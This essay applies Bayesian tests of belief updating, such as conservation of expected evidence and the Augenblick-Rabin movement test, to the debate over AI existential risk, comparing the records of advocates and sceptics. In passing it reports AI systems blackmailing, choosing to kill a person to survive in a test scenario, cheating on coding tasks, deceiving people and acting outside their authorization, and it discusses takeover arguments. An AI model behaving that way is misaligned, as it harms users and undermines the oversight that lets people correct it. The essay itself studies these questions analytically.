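Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's account of two experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. In one, people put saliva on a strip of paper to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed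 colour. People who hoped to see green waited much longer before accepting the result.

In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, and could stop as soon as they were sure. The information was damning. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, but those who liked him kept turning over more.

An honest person might also stare longer at the bad result, so a longer look doesn't necessarily mean that people demand more evidence for what they don't want to believe. Suppose that 5% of people have the deficiency, and that a real test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 who have it get bad news, and so do 95 of the 950 who don't. So 68% of the people with bad news are healthy, while fewer than 1% of those with good news have the deficiency. It makes sense to check a bad result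 again, even for someone who doesn't mind how it turns out.

In 2020, the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this difficulty about research on political reasoning. People with different political loyalties usually start with different beliefs as well as different wishes. If they react differently to the same evidence, their earlier beliefs may be the cause, and they may all be reasoning honestly.

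The objection seems to apply to the findings of *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006). In two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, people rated arguments for their own side as stronger, argued against opposing arguments, and accepted supporting ones uncritically. But someone who already has good evidence that gun control saves lives should expect an argument against it to contain a mistake, and can reasonably look for one.

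The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that avoids this problem. He asked people to estimate a quantity, such as a crime rate, by choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their estimate, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they considered both messages equally likely, neither message was evidence about the source, and their earlier beliefs about the quantity couldn't explain trusting one message more than the other. Thaler found that people still trusted the source more when its message suited their politics, on several subjects including immigration, crime and climate change.

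We could test Ruth in the same way, but only with questions that have known answers. Nobody knows the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can truthfully tell her that her estimate is too low.

### What honest changes of mind look like

In an honest record of beliefs, today's probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities one expects to hold after new evidence. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and we can check it without knowing who is right. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI and is waiting for a report. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the report will be alarming, which would raise her estimate to 24%. To be consistent, she must plan to lower it to 4% if the report is reassuring, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. If she expected to be more worried whatever the report contained, she should be more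 worried already.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test. They measure two things:

- Movement is the sum of the squares of a person's changes in belief.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability she gives. It is highest at 50%, and zero when she is certain either way.

For a rational person, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty, so if she changes her mind a lot, she should on average end up surer of the answer. To see why, let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of *q* is *p*. Expected movement is the average of (*q* − *p*)², which therefore equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is (*p* − *p*²) minus the average of (*q* − *q*²), which equals the same amount because the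 average of *q* is *p*.

Ruth's plans for the report pass the test. Her expected movement is 0.3 × 0.14² + 0.7 × 0.06², or 0.0084. Her uncertainty is 0.09 now and will be 0.0816 on average after she reads the report, so the expected fall is also 0.0084.

Now suppose she goes from 10% to 1% when she loses faith in an argument, then back to 10% when she finds another. Each change is 0.09, which squared is 0.0081, so her total movement is 2 × 0.0081, or 0.0162. She ends up as uncertain as she began, so the fall in uncertainty is zero.

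This counts only slightly against Ruth, because the two quantities have to be equal only on average, and honest people sometimes learn something and then learn that it was wrong. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that a rational person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. Ruth would have to go from 10% to 1% and back about a hundred times before her record alone was that suspicious.

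An average over many records can show much more than a single record can. Someone who honestly gives a catastrophe a 1% chance should think there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that she will ever return to 10%, because otherwise the average of her future probabilities would be above 1%. If 200 people drop to 1% on 200 unrelated questions, we would expect no more than about 20 ever to return to 10%. If 100 did, many must have dropped too far or come back too easily.

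The questions have to be unrelated. If 200 effective altruists all lower their estimates after one discouraging paper and raise them after one impressive new AI, they are all reacting to the same two events, so we can hardly learn more from their changes of mind than from Ruth's alone.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so the amount of movement seems to depend partly on temperament. Prices in a large sports-betting market came close to passing the test.

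In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to a nationally representative survey of the wages people expected to earn. Average movement was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty, and simulations suggested that measurement error was unlikely to account for all of the difference.

None of these results shows that anyone's reasoning was motivated, because people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before also change their beliefs too much.

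### Why a frozen belief passes the test

The charge against AI risk prioritization is that people's conclusion moved too little. If Ruth says 10% every month for ten years, her belief doesn't move and her uncertainty doesn't fall, so she perfectly passes a test that compares the two, whatever she read in those years.

Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect too little movement in some cases, such as when people become very confident on question after question while their beliefs hardly move. It needs many records to do this, because a single record with little movement may be honest. Someone watching a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe may honestly go from 50% to certainty in tiny daily steps, and the squares of those steps, which the test adds up to measure movement, come to almost nothing. Ruth hasn't become more confident, so this version of the test doesn't catch her either.

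They also mention a test that might be better at detecting motivated beliefs. If we know which probability people would like to hold, we can check whether their beliefs drift towards it by multiplying each change in belief by the distance from that probability and seeing whether the products average zero. Ruth's changes are all zero, so her products are too, and she would pass any test that works this way, as would anyone else whose beliefs never change.

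Staying at 10% is right if nothing relevant happens, so her belief is suspicious only if she learned something that should have changed it. To judge that, we also need to know when she gave up an argument, when she began looking for another, and what else she believed at the time.

### Five signs of a frozen conclusion

Suppose Ruth is 32% confident, because of argument A, that AI risk should come first. She gives up A in March, and in June she finds B, an equally strong argument that is new to her.

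| Month | If she follows the arguments | If her conclusion is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| January | 32% | 32% |
| March, after giving up A | 5% | 32% |
| June, after finding B | 32% | 32% |

The two Ruths would give the same answers to a survey in January and another in June, and would differ only in March. The most direct sign that Ruth's conclusion didn't depend on her arguments is therefore that her confidence didn't drop between losing one argument and finding another.

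One possible innocent explanation is that A was never her real reason, just as the woman who trusted her doctor didn't rely on the biology she explained to her friend. We could check this by asking her in January how confident she would be if A turned out to be wrong. If she says 30%, she can fairly stay near that in March, but if she says 5% and then stays at 32%, she can't use this defence.

Ruth's confidence could also fall too little without any motive. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Suppose Ruth had treated A as having a likelihood ratio of 5 when it was 9, then replaced it with an argument whose ratio was only 1.2 and treated that as 2. Her confidence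 would fall from 21% to 10%, when it should have fallen from 32% to 6%. To rule this out, we would look at how she handles strong and weak arguments on questions where she has nothing to gain.

**A search for replacements that begins only after the loss** is harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth normally comes across a new argument for putting AI first about once every two years. The chance that she comes across one within two months of giving up A is then about 8%. If she has lost three arguments and found a replacement within two months each time, she almost certainly went looking for them.

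But an honest person would probably look for new arguments too. While A seemed sound, she had little reason to collect others, and when it failed she had to think again. So we would want to check her notes from those months to see whether she also looked for arguments against putting AI first and reconsidered the other problems on her list. If she looked only for reasons to keep AI first, the innocent explanation fails.

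One sign of motivated reasoning, based on Lewis's failure of belief propagation, is **dependent beliefs that don't change** when the belief they rest on does. Suppose Ruth used to expect a single AI to take over suddenly, and now expects a gradual loss of control to many AIs. If she still works on the same project, she may have a good reason, because she has spent eight years learning to do it and would be a beginner at anything else. It is better to look at choices and expectations that don't depend on her training, such as what she advises a student with no experience to study, where she donates, and which warning signs she expects. If none of these has changed, her training can't explain why.

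Everyone sometimes applies **stricter scrutiny to one side**, and as the saliva test showed, this can be reasonable. Ruth may check a sceptical paper more carefully than an alarming one because she has already seen good evidence that AI is dangerous. To test whether this is her reason, we could show her only the methods of several studies and ask her to rate them before she knows what they found. If she rates a survey highly, then finds faults in its sampling after learning that the results were reassuring, her earlier beliefs about AI don't explain why she missed those faults at first. They might explain why she looked again, so we would also want to see whether she does so when a result is surprisingly alarming.

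The last sign is **having no stated condition for changing one's mind**. Ruth could state one by giving the probability she would hold if a particular event happened. She could fairly object that no single event would settle a question about the distant future, and that her view rests on many small pieces of evidence, but the event doesn't have to be decisive.

People find it much easier to say what would make them more worried about AI than what would make them less worried. But someone who says what would raise her estimate of the risk, and how likely that is, has also committed herself to lowering the estimate if it doesn't happen, though she may not notice. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI, and a 20% chance of a serious AI accident within two years, which would raise her estimate to 30%. By conservation of expected evidence, two years without an accident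 must lower her estimate to 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If she still says 10% after two years without an accident, she should be able to point to something else she learned in that time that raised it again.

These five signs shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. Someone who is slow to change her mind about anything would probably show no drop in March, give students the same advice and still say 10% after two quiet years. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8. If all three come from one habit, the combined ratio may be hardly more than 2, and the habit may have nothing to do with what she wants.

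To tell slowness from motivated reasoning, we can compare how quickly Ruth responds to good and bad news for her conclusion. If she is merely slow, she should take as long to become more confident when an objection to AI risk fails as she takes to become less confident when an argument for it fails. If she updates within a week in the first case but takes two years in the second, slowness isn't enough to explain the difference.

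Brown and Chan found this kind of asymmetry in their wage survey, where people changed their expectations more when job offers were higher than they had expected than when offers were lower. We would see this if people believed what they wanted to about their pay, but it may also have an innocent explanation. Someone can turn down a low offer and keep looking, so a high offer may be better evidence of what she will end up earning.

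### Tests on groups

Few people keep a monthly record of their confidence, so we can seldom check most of these signs. Lewis suggested studying groups of people instead. He was trying to solve a problem with Oliver, who might say that people involved with the opera rate its benefits so highly because they know more about it. An outsider can't easily tell this kind of knowledge from bias.

One test he suggested was whether people who came across the opera first make Oliver's claim more often. A difference would mean that one group or the other is probably biased, and the same test would work for AI. Suppose the organisers of a course on world problems randomly choose 100 students to read about AI before pandemics, and another 100 to read the same material in the opposite order. At the end, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second rank AI as the top priority. If reading order had no effect,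 a difference that large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such courses.

The order has to be chosen at random because people who were already fascinated by AI would otherwise tend to read about it first, and the order would merely reflect their earlier views. Even with random assignment, we would learn only that the order affected the students' answers, not which group was closer to the truth or whether the students wanted their conclusions to be true. The firefighter experiments suggest that people may hold on to the first good story they hear even when they have no stake in it.

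Another of his tests is whether people who reason better tend to switch from one cause to another. If they tend to move from the opera to malaria charities, that counts against the opera, and against the idea that its supporters have special knowledge. As with moves from global poverty to AI, we have to compare the proportion of each group that switches, not the number of people. We also need a measure of good reasoning that doesn't depend on which cause someone supports. If people who prioritize AI risk judge how well others reason by whether they come to agree about AI, they will find that the best reasoners always move their way. Accuracy in forecasting elections or wars would be a fairer measure.

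Lewis also proposed checking whether insiders can predict how general opinion will change. If they know something others don't, outsiders should tend to adopt their view as the evidence becomes public. We could ask insiders and well-informed outsiders to predict what a panel of neutral experts will think in five years, then compare their accuracy over many questions. Insiders who were merely biased would expect the panel to move towards their view and would usually be wrong.

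This test can go wrong if insiders can change the consensus themselves. A well-funded field can pay for research, train the next generation of experts and give talks to the people who will sit on the panel. Opinion may then move as the insiders predicted, even if they had no special knowledge. Including questions that nobody can settle by persuasion is therefore safer, such as how well an AI system will do next year on a benchmark its developers haven't seen.

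## Which of these signs do advocates and sceptics of AI risk show?

Hardly anyone in the debate about AI has kept a monthly record like Ruth's, but several people on each side have published what they believed, and why, at more than one date. These statements are better evidence than memories of what a community used to think, though they aren't a random sample. People who lose an argument are probably more likely to write about it if they became less confident than if they carried on as before.

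### Advocates who gave up an argument

Garfinkel and MacAskill both lost confidence in the classic argument, and both cut their estimates of the danger by a factor of about ten or more. So neither shows the most direct sign of a conclusion held regardless of the arguments.

MacAskill's estimate has since gone back up. In 2025 he gave 1% to 10% for AI alone, against less than 1% for all causes in 2019. He repeated the 2025 range in his answer to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger. His low estimate depended partly on his doubt that transformative AI would arrive this century, so it should have risen when he came to think such AI might be only a few years away, whereas a rise he could have predicted would be suspicious.

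We can also check whether people's advice changed when their arguments did. MacAskill now wants people to pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down later. Yudkowsky's advice has changed even more. He founded his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, according to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's hostile review of his 2025 book with Soares. In that book, he and Soares ask governments everywhere to stop companies from building one. But most of that reversal came from deciding that AI was dangerous, so it is little evidence of what he would do if he had to give up one particular argument for the danger.

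Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but was writing for himself, thought it mattered much more whether people agreed that slowing down would be good than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. This is reasonable, since people should stay off a bridge whether its chance of collapsing is 30% or 90%. But his advice would stay the same over most of the range that people argue about, so we can't use it to test whether his beliefs respond to arguments.

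### Which came first, the loss or the replacement?

If advocates looked for new arguments only when the classic one failed, the new arguments should have appeared afterwards. Most of the dates come from Garfinkel's 2020 discussion with readers.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Hanson and Grace publish criticisms of the classic argument |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears, with one chapter on futures in which many powers compete |
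| 2016 | Christiano is writing about how to align AI built with familiar methods, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |
| Summer 2017 | Max Daniel hears staff at important organisations say that something else has replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view |
| February 2018 | Christiano publishes an influential post against a sudden jump |
| 2019 | Hubinger and his co-authors publish their paper on mesa-optimizers |

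Christiano's alternative was in print about a year before Daniel heard that the classic view had been replaced. If people had invented it to rescue their conclusion, we would expect the reverse order. Daniel also thought Christiano might have had the same concerns all along and only later explained them in public.

The dates don't settle the matter, because Christiano's 2016 writing was largely about how to make AI safe. Someone who believed the classic argument could have ignored that writing, then adopted it as her reason for prioritizing AI when the classic argument failed. To rule this out, we would need to know when individuals started to rely on his writing.

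The timing is less clear for the worry that training produces the wrong goals. Carlsmith remembers a conversation about it in 2018, under the older name "optimization daemons", so the idea is older than the 2019 paper. But the classic view had already begun to lose support by 2018. The worry's late arrival isn't very suspicious, because it refines the classic argument and doesn't replace the sudden jump.

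### Criticism that took ten years to work

Garfinkel's strongest evidence of uneven scrutiny was that the criticisms that changed people's minds could apparently have been made years earlier. He saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written Christiano's 2018 post in the mid-2000s. People also became more optimistic because modern AI learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, but learning systems had largely taken over by the time Bostrom's book came out. Garfinkel also recalled a sense among his colleagues that all the existing criticisms were weak.

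Dai objected that people on LessWrong had already noticed many of the problems and linked to four examples of his own, and Garfinkel accepted the point. This shows that Dai and the other critics had not looked only for arguments on one side. It also reflects more badly on everyone else, because ignoring a published objection is a worse failure than not thinking of one.

People were also slow to accept arguments in favour, though, so their slowness to accept criticism doesn't by itself show that they held it to a stricter standard. Karnofsky heard about the danger in 2007 and didn't accept it until about 2015, after Bostrom had restated the case in a widely discussed book. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for a sudden jump also reached many more people through that book. People seem to have taken years to accept arguments on either side, until someone prominent restated them, which suggests that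 they were slow or deferential more than biased.

Effective altruists may also have listened to Christiano because he was worried about AI himself. Listeners who suspect a critic of wanting to dismiss the whole subject have to consider whether he is presenting only the evidence that suits him, but they needn't do that with a critic who shares their conclusion. This is sensible, though a group that trusts only criticism from its own members will miss the objections of people who never joined.

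Carlsmith reports a much plainer case of uneven scrutiny. In 2018 he overheard someone who was worried about AI say that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". By that rule, experiments could make this person more worried but never less. Carlsmith objected that evidence doesn't work like that. But this was an offhand remark by one unnamed person, so it would be unfair to treat it as the policy of a field.

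### People who expect to be more worried later

Another sign, which follows from conservation of expected evidence, is a change of mind that the person could have predicted. Carlsmith describes one of his own in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023). He had noticed that when companies release an impressive new AI, many people who weren't worried become worried. That makes sense if they didn't expect AI to get so good so soon, but if they did, they should already have been just as worried.

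In his 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI by 2070, and a 5% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Since the catastrophe required such AI, his estimates implied a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if it was developed. He was therefore predicting that, if he saw machines better than any person at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that they would not cause such a catastrophe.

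When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be more frightened than that. If he expected to put the risk at 20% when they arrived, his estimate in 2021 should have been at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it.

The limit on how often people at 1% should expect to return to 10% is an example of a general rule: the chance that an estimate will ever be *x* times as high can't be more than 1 in *x*. So Carlsmith should have given his estimate at most a 50% chance of doubling. An honest person's estimate could double nearly half the time, so the doubling by itself is hardly evidence against him. But he could have foreseen the change by asking himself how he would feel, and that does count against his 5%.

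Carlsmith also shows how such a person could lose money. Suppose she thinks the risk will be 20% if GPT-6, which didn't exist in 2023, turns out to be frighteningly intelligent. She agrees that, if it does, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. By her present estimate the ticket would be worth $20. But when she meets the model her estimate jumps to 50%, and she has to sell for $30 something she now values at $50. (We have to pretend that someone could collect the winnings.)

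Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their overall risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably travel that mile without seeing a sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe may likewise become more worried as it approaches. But she should expect a small rise, like the one from 8% to 10%. If her estimate jumps to 50%, she must have learned something besides the fact that advanced AI is coming, or been wrong before.

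The rule also assumes that her later judgement will be better. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will feel much surer of a crash once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to be more afraid now. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then. He says he should also accept his later reaction if he meets a very advanced AI and feels calmer than he expected.

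Carlsmith thinks that he understood the arguments well enough but made a mistake because advanced AI didn't feel real to him until he could use it. This doesn't look like motivated reasoning. The mistake made him less worried than he should have been by his own standards, so it counts slightly against the idea that advocates always err towards alarm.

The same limit is very strict for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of one in five million for the risk from AI. Someone who believed it should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 1 in 500. Thorstad later called his figure too generous, but he also doubted that estimating the risk makes sense, so he might not accept that the limit applies to him. The limit applies equally to someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe, who should expect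 at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

### When the evidence changes and the argument doesn't

In 2025 several critics complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had changed their views too little. Asterisk called them "persistently unable to update their priors". Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, wrote that the two had foreseen neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable AIs friendly.

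Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence for their theory of "alien drives". An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of bad AI behaviour that they think fit the theory, including blackmail, choosing to kill a person in order to survive (in an invented scenario), cheating on programming tasks, and driving users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. They add that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody.

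Yudkowsky and Soares give AIs' friendly behaviour little weight because companies train them to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues think someone could use this reasoning to explain away any behaviour, just as someone could suspect a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of planning to poison everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares are partly right about this. We learn little about a shop assistant's mood from her smile, because her job requires it, and more if she suddenly screams at a customer. But a long career without screaming is also informative. Suppose a list of bad AI behaviour like the one they give was 90% likely to exist by 2025 if AIs have alien drives, and 45% likely if they don't. Someone who was undecided should become 67% confident in alien drives after seeing the list. If there had been no such list, her confidence should have fallen to 15%. To count the list as evidence for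 alien drives, Yudkowsky and Soares must accept that a clean record would have been strong evidence against alien drives.

Barnett and colleagues' theory has a similar weakness. People have done almost every kind of terrible thing, so hardly any behaviour would count against the claim that AIs have human drives. Barnett and colleagues accept that AIs behave strangely when users deliberately give them bizarre instructions, but they discount this because such conditions are unusual. They may be right to discount it, but they are also explaining away evidence that doesn't fit their theory.

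The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence too. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of weapons sent to Ukraine. Suppose someone is split evenly between a theory that each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike and a theory that it has no chance. Three weapons without a strike should lower her confidence in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. If the same odds applied to AI releases, twenty harmless ones would lower it to 40%, and a hundred to 12%. In the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023), Carlsmith went further and said that the lack of disasters hardly reassured him, because the argument had always been about AIs above some threshold of ability. For someone who thinks all the danger is above that threshold, even a hundred safe releases below it are no evidence against the risk.

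The two sides also disagree about whether the book still depends on a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, since a failed attempt would leave nobody to make another. They compare AIs to dragons, which are just as deadly once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that there are many stages between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They think people can find and fix problems during those stages, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when its models became much more obedient.

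The Asterisk review said that the case relied on an intelligence explosion. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that an explosion wasn't a key part of it. The blogger Zvi agreed in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and pointed out that the AI in the book's own story doesn't improve itself explosively. But this defence raises Ngo's worry again, because if the argument used to rely on a sudden jump and no longer does, its supporters have lost a premise and should be less certain than they were. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* made roughly this point, saying that the case might be plausible without some radical discontinuity but that they couldn't see how it could be certain.

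MacAskill had a similar complaint about certainty. He found the book's arguments worse than he had expected, and he couldn't see why all the safety work people might do before superintelligence would be insufficient. In a part of his review that a commenter quotes in *A reply to MacAskill*, he also called the book's proposed ban extremely unlikely and possibly harmful. Bensinger thought MacAskill was basically content with how things were going. When the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told him this was wrong, Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident and explained that he still partly associated MacAskill with his older, calmer views. But he also thought MacAskill had played down his worries. MacAskill conceded that he had worded one sentence about regulation badly, and that many readers wouldn't know how worried he was.

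### Sceptics who change their reasons

A sceptic would show the pattern that worried Ngo if she first dismissed AI risk because advanced AI was far away, then accepted that it was close but dismissed the risk because people could control it. Suppose that in 2015 she gave a 10% chance to advanced AI by 2040 and a 10% chance to catastrophe if it arrived, for a total risk of 1%. By 2025 she thinks advanced AI is 70% likely to arrive by 2040. To keep the total at 1%, she has to cut the chance of catastrophe if it arrives from 10% to about 1.4%, and to justify that cut she needs strong evidence that AI is easier to control than she thought.

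She might have it. The language models that persuaded many people that advanced AI was close also turned out to follow instructions fairly well, so the same development could have given her good reason to raise the first number and lower the second. But the second would have to fall by exactly enough to offset the rise in the first.

A real person with a dated record like this is much harder to find. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect sceptics' statements from the press, but they reconstruct general arguments and don't follow what any individual said over time. One of their examples is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who gave three reasons in a single interview in April 2024: the danger was very unlikely, a superintelligent system would probably care about human values, and talk of extinction took attention away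 from more important problems. Like the reasons Ngo heard at his conference, these were held at the same time, and they don't show that she had changed any of them.

Thorstad is a slightly better candidate. He had given his very low estimate by 2023, and in 2024 he argued that talk of existential risk distracts people from harms that AI already causes. But he kept his first reason when he added the second.

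The argument about distraction could still be a convenient fallback, because it doesn't depend on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Someone can use it while admitting that the danger is real, as long as she thinks present harms deserve more attention. She then needs to show that worrying about the danger takes attention from those harms, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry.

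Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of today's AI, wrote in 2025 that superintelligence might come relatively soon and that nobody had solved the alignment problem. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares greatly exaggerated the danger, partly because existing AIs had shown no malice and people might win a fight against a hostile one. Zvi objected that their book predicts AI will be indifferent to people, not malicious. Marcus still wrote that governments should be more concerned and that the benefits of AI might not be worth the long-term risks. Those recommendations fit his premises, so he doesn't seem to be defending a fixed conclusion that AI is nothing to worry about.

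Some people did change their verdict. Karnofsky publicly criticised the case for AI risk before he became the largest funder of work on it, and Garfinkel moved a long way toward scepticism. Changing sides can itself arouse suspicion, as when the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who first praised AI's potential and then warned about its dangers. Some of them may have had bad motives, but their verdict did change.

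Sceptics have motives too. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, and Nick Clegg, another of the sceptics whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, worked for Meta when he said that present problems deserved people's full attention. Readers outside the industry may also prefer not to believe that they will be killed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, warned that "we have every incentive to disbelieve" the book's arguments. This seems right about the prospect of dying, but an alarming belief can also appeal to people by making them feel important or giving them a cause and a group of friends.

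### What people said would change their minds

The clearest prediction was also wrong. According to Shariatmadari, Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is a reason to trust his forecasts less, but it doesn't refute his later arguments about AI, which concern a different technology. Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

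Karnofsky also changed his mind after a failed prediction, in his case about how AI researchers would receive Bostrom's book, but he reported the prediction only afterwards. If he had published it beforehand, we could be more confident that he hadn't chosen the test after seeing the result.

In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith listed developments that someone who thinks AI is safe should expect to see:

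- another "AI winter", meaning a long slump in progress
- great progress in understanding what happens inside AI systems
- training methods that let people supervise AIs more capable than themselves
- no signs of AIs deceiving people or cheating to get rewards
- slow, well-coordinated progress
- academic reviewers exposing mistakes in the arguments for catastrophe

By October 2026 there had been no AI winter, and companies had reported agents acting outside their authorization. Anyone who expected the list to come true should therefore be more worried than in 2023, unless progress on the other items has made up for it. Carlsmith told the Future of Life Institute in June 2023 that he could become less worried overall if he saw great progress in controlling AI while people were refuting the old arguments. He didn't say how much progress he would need, so it would be hard to tell whether he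 had kept his word.

Barnett and colleagues didn't say what would change their minds either, but their argument implies a test. If people make AI safe by finding problems and fixing them, the problems they find in one model should become rarer in its successors. Some agents exceeded their authorization in 2026, but that doesn't settle the question by itself, because Yudkowsky and Soares could call it an alien drive and Barnett and colleagues could call it a fault to fix. Barnett and colleagues should become less confident if companies try for several years to stop this behaviour and it still becomes more common in more capable models, while Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if it nearly disappears, even under conditions that developers didn't train for.

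MacAskill made a forecast that people may be able to check sooner. He expects that once AI does all the work of AI research, a year will bring as much progress as three to five years do at the present rate. He gave a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger acceleration and said he could easily change his mind. Nobody had fully automated AI research by October 2026, so his forecast could not yet be checked.

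| Sign | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' confidence doesn't fall when an argument fails | Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders say the case never needed a sudden jump | Garfinkel and MacAskill made large cuts | Absent in those two; not known for most |
| Sceptics' confidence doesn't fall when an argument fails | No dated case | Karnofsky changed sides | Not known |
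| Advocates look for a new argument only after losing one | The 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers came after the classic view lost support | Christiano's alternative was in print by 2016 | Mostly absent |
| Sceptics look for a new argument only after losing one | Thorstad added the distraction argument later | He hadn't given up his first reason | Not known |
| Advocates' advice doesn't change | Bensinger's advice is the same across a wide range of risks | MacAskill's and Yudkowsky's advice changed | Mostly absent |
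| Sceptics' advice doesn't change | No dated case | Marcus wants governments to be more concerned | Not known |
| Advocates scrutinise criticism more strictly | Good criticisms had little effect for ten years; the remark Carlsmith overheard | Dai and others published criticisms; favourable arguments were slow to spread too | Present in places; motive not known |
| Sceptics scrutinise alarming evidence more strictly | Barnett and colleagues discount strange behaviour under unusual conditions | Their reason for doing so may be good | Weak evidence |
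| Advocates could have predicted their change of mind | Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled | He had been too calm, and he corrected it | Present once, but not in the direction of alarm |
| Sceptics could have predicted their change of mind | Very low estimates leave almost no room for later worry | Thorstad doubts that such estimates make sense | Not known |
| Advocates don't say what would change their minds | Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour little weight | Carlsmith said what would reassure him, without figures | Mixed |
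| Sceptics don't say what would change their minds | Hardly any behaviour would count against "human drives" | Barnett and colleagues' argument implies a test | Mixed |
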